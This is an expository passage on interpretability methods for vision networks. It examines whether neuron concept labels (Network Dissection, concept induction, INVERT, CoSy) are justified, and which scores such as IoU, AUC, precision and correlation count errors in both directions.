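A formula can only use concepts that people have outlined in the images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove this limit with a segmentation model, a network that labels each pixel of a photograph with a word from a list the user writes. The formula search then works as before.

On ADE20K, the machine-made regions gave a slightly higher mean IoU than human outlines for the strongest range of activations (0.079 against 0.070), but only 56% of the labels were the same. Some labels differ only in wording, such as "video player" instead of "CD player". Others differ because of errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. A higher IoU does not make up for such errors, because it could result from a filter responding to both objects while the model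 gives them the same label.

The method is more useful where no suitable annotations exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a ResNet-50 trained to recognise species of birds. When they used ADE20K's annotated scenes, the formulas for the network's filters included "pool table" and "car". Switching to photographs of birds and a word list covering species, colours and body parts raised mean IoU for the strongest range from 0.052 to 0.077. In a study with 100 participants, people rated the new formulas 4.30 out of 5 on average for relevance to the task, compared with 1.51 for the formulas based on ADE20K.

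Users can also inspect a filter's activations, add words that seem missing and rerun the search. For one filter, the search first produced a formula of "trade name", "brand name" and similar terms. After La Rosa and Gilpin added words for shop windows, the formula included them and its IoU rose. They argue that this method keeps the explanation faithful because the search discards any new word that fits the activations less well than the old ones. That protects against bad suggestions, but the user chose the new words by looking at the same activations used to score the formula. The higher IoU would be stronger evidence if it also held on photographs the user had not seen.

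## The view that concept labels claim too much

Long formulas and larger sets of filters are attempts to find a better label. Sceptics doubt that even a label such as "bus" is justified when a neuron misses many buses or fires on many other things. They warn against over-attribution, which is giving a neuron a label that its responses don't fully support.

Gale and colleagues, mostly psychologists at the University of Bristol, make the most detailed sceptical case. They measured hit rates and false-alarm rates for thousands of units in AlexNet. A group at Kansas State University that labels neurons itself has added evidence, less intentionally, by publishing how often those neurons fire on images that don't show the labelled concept.

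### Grandmother cells as a standard

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in the Bristol group had already found units whose labels were justified. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to hold words in short-term memory. Some units became perfectly selective. One unit for the letter "j", for example, responded more strongly to every item with that letter than to any item without it.

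The group displays such results in jitterplots. Each dot is one item, and its horizontal position shows the unit's activation. The dots are spread arbitrarily along the vertical axis so that they don't hide one another. The dots for one category form a separate cloud on the right if the unit is perfectly selective, but overlap with the rest if it is an ordinary unit.

Bowers and colleagues think these units developed because the network had to keep several words active at once, and overlapping patterns would have blended into an ambiguous mixture. No such units appeared when the network learned words one at a time. AlexNet assigns each photograph to a single category, so by this reasoning it has little need for such units.

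To find out, Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded 233 of the 256 filters in conv5 and about 60% of the neurons in each of the next two dense layers, fc6 and fc7. Leaving out misclassified photographs favours the network, since a unit can't fail simply because the whole network got the picture wrong. They then compared several measures of selectivity:

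| Measure | What it reports about a unit |
|---|---|
| Localist selectivity | Whether every image of one class activates it more than every other image |
| Precision | The largest share of its 60 strongest images that belongs to one class |
| Class selectivity | How far its mean activation for one class exceeds its mean for all other images |
| Recall at perfect precision | The share of a class that activates it more than any image of another class |
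| Maximum informedness | Its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, for the class and threshold that make the difference largest |
| Activation maximization | Whether people recognise an object in pictures that a program generates to activate it strongly |

No unit in AlexNet was nearly as selective as those in the recurrent networks. The most selective units had a low hit rate, a high false-alarm rate or both. Measures of precision and class selectivity made the units look much more selective than they were.

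It is easy to see why class selectivity does so. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* is where the measure comes from, and the 2018 paper defines it as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its best class and μ_rest its mean for all other images. A unit that fires on one butterfly and on nothing else scores a perfect 1, even if it ignores every other butterfly. Or suppose that a unit fires equally strongly on 10% of one class and 1% of everything else. It scores (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.10 + 0.01), or 0.82, with a hit rate of only 10%. The 2018 paper acknowledges a different weakness, which is that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

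Generated pictures have a similar problem. One picture made for a conv5 filter looks like a lighthouse, which is good reason to suspect that the filter responds to lighthouses. But the program searches for whatever activates the filter most, so the picture can't show how the filter responds to ordinary photographs of lighthouses, or of church towers.

### Sixty images out of 721,536

The precision measure is based on the test Zhou and colleagues used to claim that object detectors emerge in networks trained on scenes. For neuron 1199 in fc6, 59 of the 60 images that activate it most strongly show Monarch butterflies, so its precision is 98%, well above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required. But Gale and colleagues had 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, and the other 1,182 activated the neuron less strongly than those 60 images did. If the neuron counted as active only for those 60 images,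 its hit rate would be 4.8%.

The 60 strongest images for a neuron are about one in 12,000 of the collection. Imagine two neurons whose 60 strongest images are all Monarchs. The next 1,181 images are the remaining Monarchs for the first neuron, and a random mixture of teapots, dogs and trucks for the second. Both have a precision of 100%, although the first separates Monarchs perfectly and the second responds to only a few of them. People can't distinguish the two by looking at the top images, however carefully they judge them.

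Lowering the threshold brings in more Monarchs but also more of everything else. Gale and colleagues put the false-alarm rate of neuron 1199 above 99%, which sounds as if it fires on nearly every picture. What they mean is that more than 99% of the images that activate it show something other than a Monarch. That figure is one minus the positive predictive value. The neuron's maximum informedness is 0.91, so at its best threshold it fires on at least 91% of Monarchs and at most 9% of other images. (At that threshold, the share of wrong images could be no higher than about 98%, so the 99% presumably includes weaker activations.)

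The neuron can score this well on one measure and this badly on another because Monarchs are rare, making up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs. Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would add about 7,200 other images, or nearly six for every Monarch.

Thresholds aside, Gale and colleagues' test is also strict because it scores units against ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which are narrow. About 120 of them are dog breeds. A filter that fired on every dog and nothing else would have a false-alarm rate of about 12% as a husky detector, and fewer than 1% of the images that activated it would show huskies. It would fail the test, although "dog" would be an excellent label. The results are therefore evidence against units being detectors of particular classes, but weaker evidence about whether units respond to broader categories or to object parts.

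The researchers also tested a few filters that Network Dissection had already labeled as detectors, including filters for buses. These filters came from VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, trained on either ImageNet or places, and they too had poor hit rates and high false-alarm rates. The researchers counted a filter as active whenever its activation was above zero, whereas Network Dissection counts only the strongest 0.5% of activations. The looser threshold inflates the false-alarm rates, so these are partly a product of the test. But it can only raise the hit rates, so the missed objects are stronger evidence against the labels.

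### Naming neurons from whole images

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, aimed to show that neuron labels can be trusted. They trained a ResNet50V2 to classify photographs into ten scene types, such as "street", "bathroom" and "skyscraper", and tried to label the 64 neurons in a dense layer near the end of the network. Dense-layer neurons have no activation mask to compare with an object's outline, so the labels have to come from lists of the objects in each photograph.

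Their method, concept induction, starts by running 1,370 photographs through the network. For each neuron, the positive examples are the photographs that produce at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negative examples are those that produce at most 20%. A program searches about two million categories from Wikipedia for a description that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones. It ranks the candidates by

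coverage = (positives the label fits + negatives it does not fit) / all examples

Coverage is a poor guide when negative examples far outnumber positive ones, as they seem to here. With 20 positives and 980 negatives, a label that fits no photograph would score 0.98. This probably explains why nearly every label in the study scored above 0.98, including some that failed completely. Neuron 60 got the label "paper towels, jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but it did not fire on any of the 87 pictures found in a web search for those words.

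Dalal and colleagues tested the labels by downloading up to 200 pictures for each one from Google Images and running 80% of them through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if its neuron fired on at least 80% of these pictures, "regardless of how much or how often it activates for non-target images". Of the 50 neurons that responded to anything, 20 had their labels confirmed. Another 11 fired less often on pictures of their own label than on pictures of other labels.

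The test therefore measures in only one direction, but the researchers also published how often the neurons fire on pictures with other labels. Of the 20 confirmed neurons, 13 fire on more than half of those pictures.

| Neuron | Confirmed label | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 22 | skyscraper | 99.4% | 54.9% |
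| 0 | building | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| 43 | central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% |

"Fires" here means any activation above zero. The study's captions give a threshold of 80% of the maximum, but Dalal and colleagues later reported the same figures for activations above zero, and only that threshold fits the other data. On a held-out set of pictures, neuron 22 has a median activation of 4.42 for skyscrapers and 0.33 for everything else. The second median could not be so low if more than half of the other pictures came close to the neuron's maximum.

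Some of neuron 22's false alarms may be responses to real skyscrapers, because the other pictures apparently include results of searches for "skyscraper, river" and "edifice, skyscraper". But those results make up only about 5% of the total, so they can't explain a false-alarm rate of 54.9%.

### One neuron, three confirmed labels

Neuron 18 is the clearest case of over-attribution in these data. Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways of choosing a label. The first, CLIP-Dissect, uses a model trained on images and text to pick from 20,000 common English words. For the second, they gave GPT-4, a language model, the lists of objects and asked what set the positive examples apart.

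Concept induction labelled neuron 18 "slope" (hit rate 92.1%), CLIP-Dissect labelled it "dining" (93.5%) and GPT-4 labelled it "outdoor scenery" (92.1%). All three labels were confirmed, though a neuron can hardly be a detector of both dining and outdoor scenery. Neuron 18 also fires on at least 70% of all other pictures, so a label needs only a small advantage to reach the 80% threshold for confirmation.

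All three labels also passed a Mann–Whitney test on the held-out pictures, which checks whether pictures showing the labelled concept tend to rank higher by activation than the rest. The test helps rule out labels unrelated to the neuron, but a neuron can pass without being a good detector, because even a modest difference in ranks becomes statistically significant with enough pictures.

The same thing happened when the Kansas group repeated the procedure with a different network and image collection. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, 32 of 64 neurons passed the 80% threshold, and 29 of those also passed the Mann–Whitney test. One of the 29, a "snowy mountain" neuron, fires on 95% of snowy mountains and 52.6% of other pictures. The "city" neuron also passed, though on the held-out pictures it fired on 80% of cities and 71% of other pictures.

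Of the 32 confirmed neurons, 18 fire on more than half of the pictures for other labels. The case study's text describes this rate differently, as the share of the *same* pictures on which a different neuron fires. Its statistics fit the original definition better, because where the rate is just over 50%, the median activation for other pictures is just above zero. Five of the 32 neurons fell below the 80% threshold on the held-out pictures, though with only about 20 pictures per label, some of that is chance.

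*Neurosymbolic Hidden Neuron Analysis in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a tutorial by Dalal, Sen Sarma and colleagues that covers the same experiment, describes neuron 7 as "highly specialized for snowy mountain features". The neuron fires on 80% of pictures for "snow, mountain" and on 39.6% of the others. That is a real preference, but the neuron responds to too many unrelated pictures to be called highly specialized.

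### How often a detection is wrong

The Kansas group recognised the problem of false alarms early. In their error-margin paper, Dalal and colleagues note that a neuron is of little use for telling what a network has detected if it often fires on things other than its labelled concept. They therefore attach an error margin to each label, but as the "buffet" neuron showed, this margin is a false-alarm rate, not the chance that a detection is wrong.

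The chance that a detection is right, the positive predictive value, follows from the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F and the share p of images that show the concept:

PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

Neuron 22 fires on 99.4% of images that show a skyscraper (H) and 54.9% of those that don't (F). If 10 images in 1,000 show a skyscraper, the neuron fires on all ten and on about 543 others, so only 1.8% of the images it fires on show one. Requiring neurons 22, 26, 54 and 63 to fire together lowers H to 80.6% and F to 13.1%. The four then fire together on eight of the ten skyscraper images and about 130 others.

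| Images that show a skyscraper | Detections that are right, neuron 22 | Detections that are right, all four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 41% |
| 50% | 64% | 86% |

The four neurons have an error margin of 13.1%, but their detections would be wrong that often only if about half of all images showed skyscrapers. If one image in ten showed them, 59% of the detections would be wrong.

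A stricter threshold greatly reduces the false alarms. If each of the four neurons has to exceed 20% of its maximum, they fire together on only 0.9% of other pictures. But the paper gives hit rates only for activations above zero, so it doesn't show how many skyscrapers the stricter rule would miss.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which images count as "other". To check their margins, the researchers paid crowd workers to complete the annotations of 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, the collection they had used to train the network. On the photographs without skyscrapers, the four neurons fired together 3.0% of the time, less than a quarter of the rate for web pictures. If the hit rate stayed the same, 21% of detections would be right when skyscrapers appear in 1% of images, and 75% when they appear in 10%. These figures are much better, but they apply to photographs like the training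 images.

Other margins did not hold in ADE20K. At the 20% threshold, the false-alarm rate for "buffet" rose from 12.4% on web pictures to 25.8% in ADE20K, and the rate for "crosswalk" rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the margins from web pictures hold or improve, partly because many concepts passed a significance test for lower activity in ADE20K. But at the 40% threshold, eight of the 21 concepts that passed had a higher false-alarm rate in ADE20K, so passing the test does not guarantee that a margin holds.

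The later tutorial redefines "error margin" as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This equals informedness at a fixed threshold, and is 44 percentage points for neuron 22 and 67 for the group of four. The new definition is better for comparing neurons because it counts both kinds of error and doesn't depend on how common the concept is. But it can't give the chance that a particular detection is wrong, because that chance does depend on how common the concept is.

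### What an unreliable detector can still contribute

Defenders of concept labels can accept all these numbers. A neuron may respond to a concept far more than chance would predict, and help the network recognise it, without being a reliable detector on its own. Gale and colleagues themselves distinguish the claim that networks contain object detectors from the stronger claim that they contain grandmother cells, and the neurons' failure to meet their standard of perfection refutes only the stronger claim.

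Odds make it easier to separate how much a neuron contributes from how rare its concept is. When a neuron fires, the odds that the concept is present are multiplied by H/F. For the Monarch neuron at its best threshold, this factor is at least 11. Most of its detections are wrong, but its firing raises the chance of a Monarch from about 1 in 580 to at least 1 in 53.

When neuron 22 fires, the odds that the picture shows a skyscraper rise by a factor of only 1.8. Its silence is much more informative. The neuron was silent on 45% of other pictures but on only one of 156 skyscraper pictures, so silence divides the odds of a skyscraper by about 70, though the exact factor is uncertain because it depends on that one picture. If 10% of images show skyscrapers, the chance falls to about 0.2% when the neuron is silent. "Skyscraper" is a misleading name for a neuron like this, but the neuron does carry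 information about skyscrapers.

Combining neurons recovers far more information about concepts than using single neurons. Dalal and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of all 64 neurons in the layer, using web pictures with and without each concept. The classifier for "skyscraper" was right on 97.4% of test pictures, and the average over 69 concepts was 91.5%. Concept induction had found no good single neuron for some of these concepts. For example, the neuron labelled "fire hydrant" fires on 5.7% of fire hydrants and 13.2% of other pictures, but the classifier for fire hydrants was right 92.5% of the time.

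This supports the view that the information is spread over many neurons, which the error-margin paper also treats as normal. It doesn't show that the layer represents fire hydrants, because hydrants usually stand on streets, which the network had learned to recognise. About half of the test pictures appear to have shown the concept, and the classifiers' detections would be less reliable where the concept is rarer. If the skyscraper classifier makes both kinds of error equally often, only about 28% of its detections would be right where 1% of images show skyscrapers.

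Neurons in a group also tend to fire on the same wrong pictures, which limits how many errors grouping can remove. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 fire on 55%, 70% and 52% of pictures without skyscrapers. If these false alarms were independent, all three would fire together on about 20% of such pictures, but Dalal and colleagues found that they do so on 29%. Other tall buildings or city streets may activate all three. If so, adding another similar neuron would remove few of the remaining errors.

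## Which scores count errors in both directions

The Kansas group's test confirmed three incompatible labels for neuron 18 because it checked only the hit rate. Some scores would have exposed the problem, but many would not. A label can be too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that fires only on dogs, or too narrow, such as "poodle" for the same neuron. Several common scores detect only one of these errors. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores, including nearly all those used in earlier studies, to find which detect both.

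### The "pets" neuron

The first example is an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. There are six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Hit rate | Positive predictive value | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The hit rate is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat", because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. Choosing the label with the best hit rate could therefore return "cat", which covers only a third of the images that activate the neuron. Positive predictive value is the same for "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows a pet and therefore an animal. Only IoU ranks "pet" first without a tie.

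### Deleting and doubling labels

Two tests apply the same idea to real neurons. Each starts with a neuron, its correct label and the images that carry the label. The missing-labels test removes the label from each of these images with probability one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random images until about twice as many carry it, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues count a fall only if it exceeds 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passes a test if it falls for more than 90% of neurons.

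The tests covered eight settings, six with vision networks and two with language models. Most of the neurons were output neurons, whose correct label is the class they represent. Hidden neurons have no known correct label, so the tests used the label with the highest IoU. The table shows how often each score fell, averaged over the eight settings.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Error it overlooks |
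|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 98.7% | 0.0% | too broad |
| AUC, neuron's activity as the truth | 95.0% | 59.2% | too broad |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | too narrow |
| AUC, concept as the truth | 52.8% | 100.0% | too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | too narrow |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | both |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | both |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | neither |
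| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | neither |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | neither |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | neither |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | neither |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and positive predictive value. It equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU and adds no separate evidence. Correlation is the Pearson correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept, and cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages. AUPRC is the area under the curve of positive predictive value against hit rate as the cut-off changes.

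The results for the two one-way measures follow from arithmetic. Adding labels can only increase the share of active images that carry the label, so positive predictive value never falls. Removing labels at random leaves the hit rate unchanged on average, and it falls by chance about as often as it rises. The 45.7% is therefore not evidence that the hit rate partly detects narrow labels.

Random additions and deletions only roughly imitate real mistakes, since someone who mislabels a poodle neuron is more likely to choose "dog" than a random set of images. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on output neurons, using real narrower and broader categories from WordNet. IoU fell for 91.6% of neurons when the label was narrower and for 99.8% when it was broader, while measures that count errors in only one direction again failed the tests.

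IoU did worse than its average on the output neurons of a network trained on places, falling for only 56.8% of them when labels were missing. This is probably because the threshold was too strict for these neurons. If a neuron is active on far fewer images than show the concept, the concept makes up nearly all of the union, and IoU nearly equals the hit rate. Removing half the labels then halves both the overlap and the union, so IoU barely changes. IoU counts both errors properly only when the neuron is active on about as many images as show the concept.

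### Why rare concepts defeat accuracy and AUC

Accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, has the same weakness as the Kansas group's coverage score. Suppose 10 images in 10,000 show a lighthouse and a neuron fires on exactly those ten. Accuracy is 100%. If five lighthouses lose their label, accuracy is still 99.95%, and if ten other images wrongly gain the label instead, it is 99.9%. IoU drops from 1 to 0.5 in both cases, because it ignores the thousands of images that neither show a lighthouse nor activate the neuron. Rank correlation has a similar problem to accuracy, because it depends largely on the order of the many inactive images.

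AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, overlooks only one of the two errors. Which one depends on whether the concept or the neuron's activity serves as the truth. With the concept as the truth, AUC is the probability that a random image with the label activates the neuron more than a random image without it, counting ties as half. After five lighthouses lose their label, each of the other five still beats the 9,990 images without a lighthouse and ties with the five unlabelled ones. AUC is

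(9,990 + 2.5) / 9,995 = 0.99975

which is hardly different from a perfect score. If ten other images gain the label instead, half of the labelled images no longer activate the neuron, and AUC drops to 0.75. With the neuron's activity as the truth, the results are the other way round: missing labels lower AUC to 0.75 and extra labels barely change it.

Informedness, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, has the same weakness as AUC with the concept as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a rescaled version, and its score fell for only 64.2% of neurons when labels were missing. Informedness counts false alarms but divides them by the huge number of images without the concept. A neuron that responded equally to all butterflies would score close to 1 for "Monarch", because other butterflies make up a tiny share of ImageNet. The score of 0.91 that Gale and colleagues found for their Monarch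 neuron therefore can't show that "Monarch" is a better label than "butterfly".

The problem becomes smaller as concepts become more common. In a collection of bird photographs where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, AUC with the concept as the ground truth passed both tests for every neuron.

Rare concepts also make scores uncertain. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a score measured on a sample of images can lie from its true value. With a probability of 95%, the error is at most

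√(3.69 / 2n)

where n is the number of images that enter the score. All images enter accuracy, but only those with the concept enter the hit rate, only the active ones enter positive predictive value, and only those in the union enter IoU. One of their simulated concepts appears in 0.1% of images, while the neuron is active on 5%. With 10,000 images, the limit is 0.43 for the hit rate, and about the same for AUC, but only 0.06 for IoU and positive predictive value.

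Yan and colleagues suggest choosing a score with a smaller error when a concept is rare. The true IoU in this example is only 0.018, so an error of 0.06 would be more than three times as large. But a small error alone doesn't make a score suitable, since accuracy has the smallest error, 0.014, and fails both label tests. Searching through many labels also widens the limits, by about 70% for Broden's 1,197 concepts, because a bad label has more chances to score well by luck.

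### Labels chosen by AUC

INVERT, the method in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, gives each neuron the label with the highest AUC, taking the concept as the truth. A method of this kind should favour narrow labels, and the paper reports that it does. When nothing restricts the search, the best label is usually a single ImageNet class, which covers 0.1% of the images. The researchers' remedy is to require that a label cover some minimum share of the collection. As they raised this minimum, neuron 88 of a ResNet-18 received three different labels:

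| Label | Share of images it covers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The minimum rules out the narrowest labels, but it doesn't make AUC a better measure of how broad a label should be. The choice of minimum determines whether this neuron is labeled as detecting three kinds of large vehicle or most motor vehicles other than cars.

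INVERT, which uses AUC, identified the correct class for 73.2% of a ResNet-18's output neurons, while Network Dissection, which uses IoU, identified it for 19.2%. This seems to be weak evidence for preferring AUC, because an output neuron produces one number per image, so Network Dissection has no activation map to compare with the annotated region. A preference for narrow labels also does no harm in this test, since each neuron's correct label is a single class, the narrowest kind available.

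*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of AUC to check labels chosen by another method. It generates images from the label with an image generator, then compares the neuron's activations for these images with its activations for a control set of ordinary photographs. It also reports the mean activation difference, which is the average activation for the generated images minus the average for the controls, divided by the controls' standard deviation. The method can test any phrase that the generator can depict, including phrases that don't appear as annotations in any image collection.

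In CoSy's test on output neurons, correct labels had an average AUC of at least 0.98, and random labels had one between 0.44 and 0.49. This test is easy because a random label is usually entirely wrong. Partly correct labels are harder to judge. A dog neuron would probably fire as strongly on generated images of poodles as on generated images of dogs in general, and few of the control photographs show dogs, so "poodle" and "dog" would score about the same. Oikarinen and colleagues also point out that some control photographs show the concept but count as not showing it. In effect, every CoSy score is computed on data with missing labels.

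This preference for narrow labels affects Kopf and colleagues' comparison of labelling methods. INVERT had the highest AUC in four of six networks and tied for the highest in a fifth. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. The two methods also share a weakness, so CoSy is unlikely to detect when one of INVERT's labels is too narrow. MILAN, which writes free descriptions such as "white areas", averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Kopf and colleagues suggest that image generators handle such abstract phrases poorly, but the score's penalty for broad labels may also lower MILAN's results.

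Oikarinen and colleagues propose using generated pictures only to measure the hit rate, asking people to judge real photographs to measure positive predictive value, and combining the two as F1. Other pairs of scores also work if each detects the errors the other misses. The harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC passes both tests for an ideal neuron, however rare its concept.

### What happens when only the strongest responses are labelled

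Studies that rely on crowd workers usually report only positive predictive value, partly because of cost. Positive predictive value requires judgements only for the images that activate a neuron, whereas correlation requires them for the whole collection. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) estimates that a full set of judgements costs about $600 for a single neuron and label.

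Some studies of language models save money by calculating correlation on a small sample, half of it inputs that activate the neuron most and half random inputs. In the label tests, the score from a version with 25 inputs of each kind fell for only 60.3% of neurons when labels were added, because the sample contains too few random inputs. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000 and the test adds its label to the same number of other images, the chance that at least one of the 25 random images gains the label is about 2.5%. In a simulation of this case, the score fell in 2.7% of trials. The other half of the sample, the inputs that activate the neuron most, can provide only the same information as positive predictive value.

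Weighting the images corrects this bias when strong responses are oversampled. The crowd-work study was more likely to sample images that strongly activate the neuron and probably show the concept, but gave them less weight in the calculation. An image 50 times as likely to be sampled as in a random draw got one fiftieth of the weight. This method needed about a thirtieth as many judgements as random sampling to produce equally accurate estimates.

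A second obstacle is that the workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so if ten images in 10,000 showed a concept, they would report it in about 1,300 images that didn't. The researchers therefore combined two workers' answers with an estimate from SigLIP, a model trained on images and text. Together, the changes cut the cost to $0.72 per label.

They then checked labels from five methods for 100 hidden neurons in a ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, and the other four averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Workers' mistakes probably lower these figures somewhat, but a label with a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a neuron's activation. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five designed to fit the whole range of a neuron's activations. Methods that use only the strongest activations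 tended to produce labels that were too specific.

### Neurons whose function is known

A score that falls when a label gets worse may still not rank the right label first. To test this, Oikarinen and colleagues paired neurons of known function with every candidate label, ranked all the pairs by score, and measured how consistently the correct pairs were at the top. This measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and close to 0 for a random one.

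| Score | Average over ten settings | 1,000 ImageNet classes | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC, concept as the truth | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

On average, IoU is only slightly better than the hit rate. Correlation is better than both, probably because it uses the strength of each activation, while IoU depends only on whether the activation passes a threshold.

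The last two columns come from the same vision transformer and show when one-way measures fail. With only ImageNet's classes as candidates, no label contains another, and positive predictive value works almost perfectly. Adding neurons and labels for broader categories, such as "dog" alongside its breeds, reduces its score to 0.08, because it no longer distinguishes a breed from the category that contains it. In studies that search for formulas with OR, some candidates always contain others, as "water OR river" contains "water".

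Cosine similarity can change sharply when a constant is added to every activation, a weakness that the label tests didn't reveal. In one network, adding 1 to every activation of a set of neurons reduced cosine similarity's result from 0.90 to 0.04 and left every other score unchanged. This shift doesn't change which images activate the neurons most, and the next layer could easily cancel it out. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore prefer correlation, but they warn that the ranking is based mostly on output neurons, which may differ systematically from hidden ones.

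### What an IoU of 0.04 guarantees

The label tests show whether a score moves in the right direction, but not whether a particular value is good. Adding random labels lowers IoU as long as IoU is higher than the ratio of active to inactive cases among those without the concept. For a filter that is active on 0.5% of pixels, this ratio is about 0.005, so IoU can pass the extra-labels test even when the label fits very badly.

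Network Dissection calls a filter a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04. If the mask and the concept have the same area, the hit rate and positive predictive value are equal, and both are

2 × 0.04 / (1 + 0.04) = 0.077

Only 7.7% of the filter's active pixels then lie in the concept. If the concept covers 0.5% of all pixels, that is still about 15 times the share expected from a random mask. Calling such a filter a "detector" overstates how well it matches the concept, but the match is unlikely to be an accident if the concept appears in many images. Even the train filter with an IoU of 0.293, one of the best that Bau and colleagues found, would have only 45% of its active pixels on trains if the areas were equal.

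When the areas differ, the same IoU can describe very different filters. The table assumes a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels.

| Share of pixels showing the concept | Highest possible IoU | Hit rate at an IoU of 0.04 | Positive predictive value at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 4.2% | 42% |

The filters in the first and last rows both count as detectors. The first filter covers much of a rare concept, but nearly all of its activity falls on something else. The last filter has almost half of its activity on a common concept but misses most of that concept.

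The second column shows that a mask covering 0.5% of the pixels can't exceed an IoU of 0.1 with a concept covering 5%, even if every active pixel lies in the concept. If the concept covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, no such mask can pass 0.04. An IoU of 0.09 could be close to the maximum possible for one concept and poor for another, so comparing filters across concepts by IoU alone is unreliable.

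### Images left out of the sum

Even a two-way score counts only the errors in the images it covers. If the "pets" neuron's IoU with each label were computed only on images with that label, "dog" would score 1, because the neuron fires on both dog images and its firing on the cat image would no longer count as an error. "Cat" would also score 1. When each case is a whole image, restricting IoU to the label's images makes it equal to the hit rate.

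Fong and Vedaldi use this rule when they score how well filters outline a concept. They compare individual pixels, so activity beside a wheel still lowers a wheel filter's score, but activity in a photograph without wheels has no effect. Under Network Dissection's rule, a wheel filter that fires on a plate gets a lower score if people have labelled any parts in that picture.

The difference can be large. Suppose ten images of 100 cells each contain wheels. In each image, the wheel covers 20 cells, and a filter is active on eight of those and two others. The IoU over these images is 80/220, or 0.36. Now add 990 images without wheels, each with one active cell. Fong and Vedaldi's rule still gives 0.36, but a sum over all 1,000 images gives 80/1,210, or 0.07. Including the added images also lowers positive predictive value from 80% to 7%.

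Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, and Net2Vec's masks may be less specific than their IoU suggests. Net2Vec also learns its outlining weights only from images that contain the concept. If plates never appear in the same pictures as wheels, training on wheels won't give a filter a negative weight for firing on plates. Both the weighted combinations and the single filters would probably score lower on a full collection of images, but the published figures don't show which would drop more. Net2Vec's second task, deciding whether a concept is present, includes images without the concept, but half of its validation images show it, so false alarms count for much less than they would at the concept's natural frequency.

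Network Dissection's rule also misses some errors, especially for textures. Broden's texture labels all come from one collection of texture photographs, so a "chequered" filter's score drops if it fires on striped or dotted surfaces, but not if it fires on windows in a street scene. This may help explain why raters rejected most of the method's texture labels in conv5.

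## How the threshold, the annotations and the images change the match

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tests filter 37 of a ResNet-18 trained on places, using photographs from two parts of Broden, ADE20K and Pascal. The filter gets the label "boat" on both, but its IoU is 0.043 on ADE20K, barely enough to count as a detector, and 0.213 on Pascal. The filter is the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the set-up. The threshold, the annotations and the photographs can each change a filter's score, and often its label too.

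### Moving the threshold

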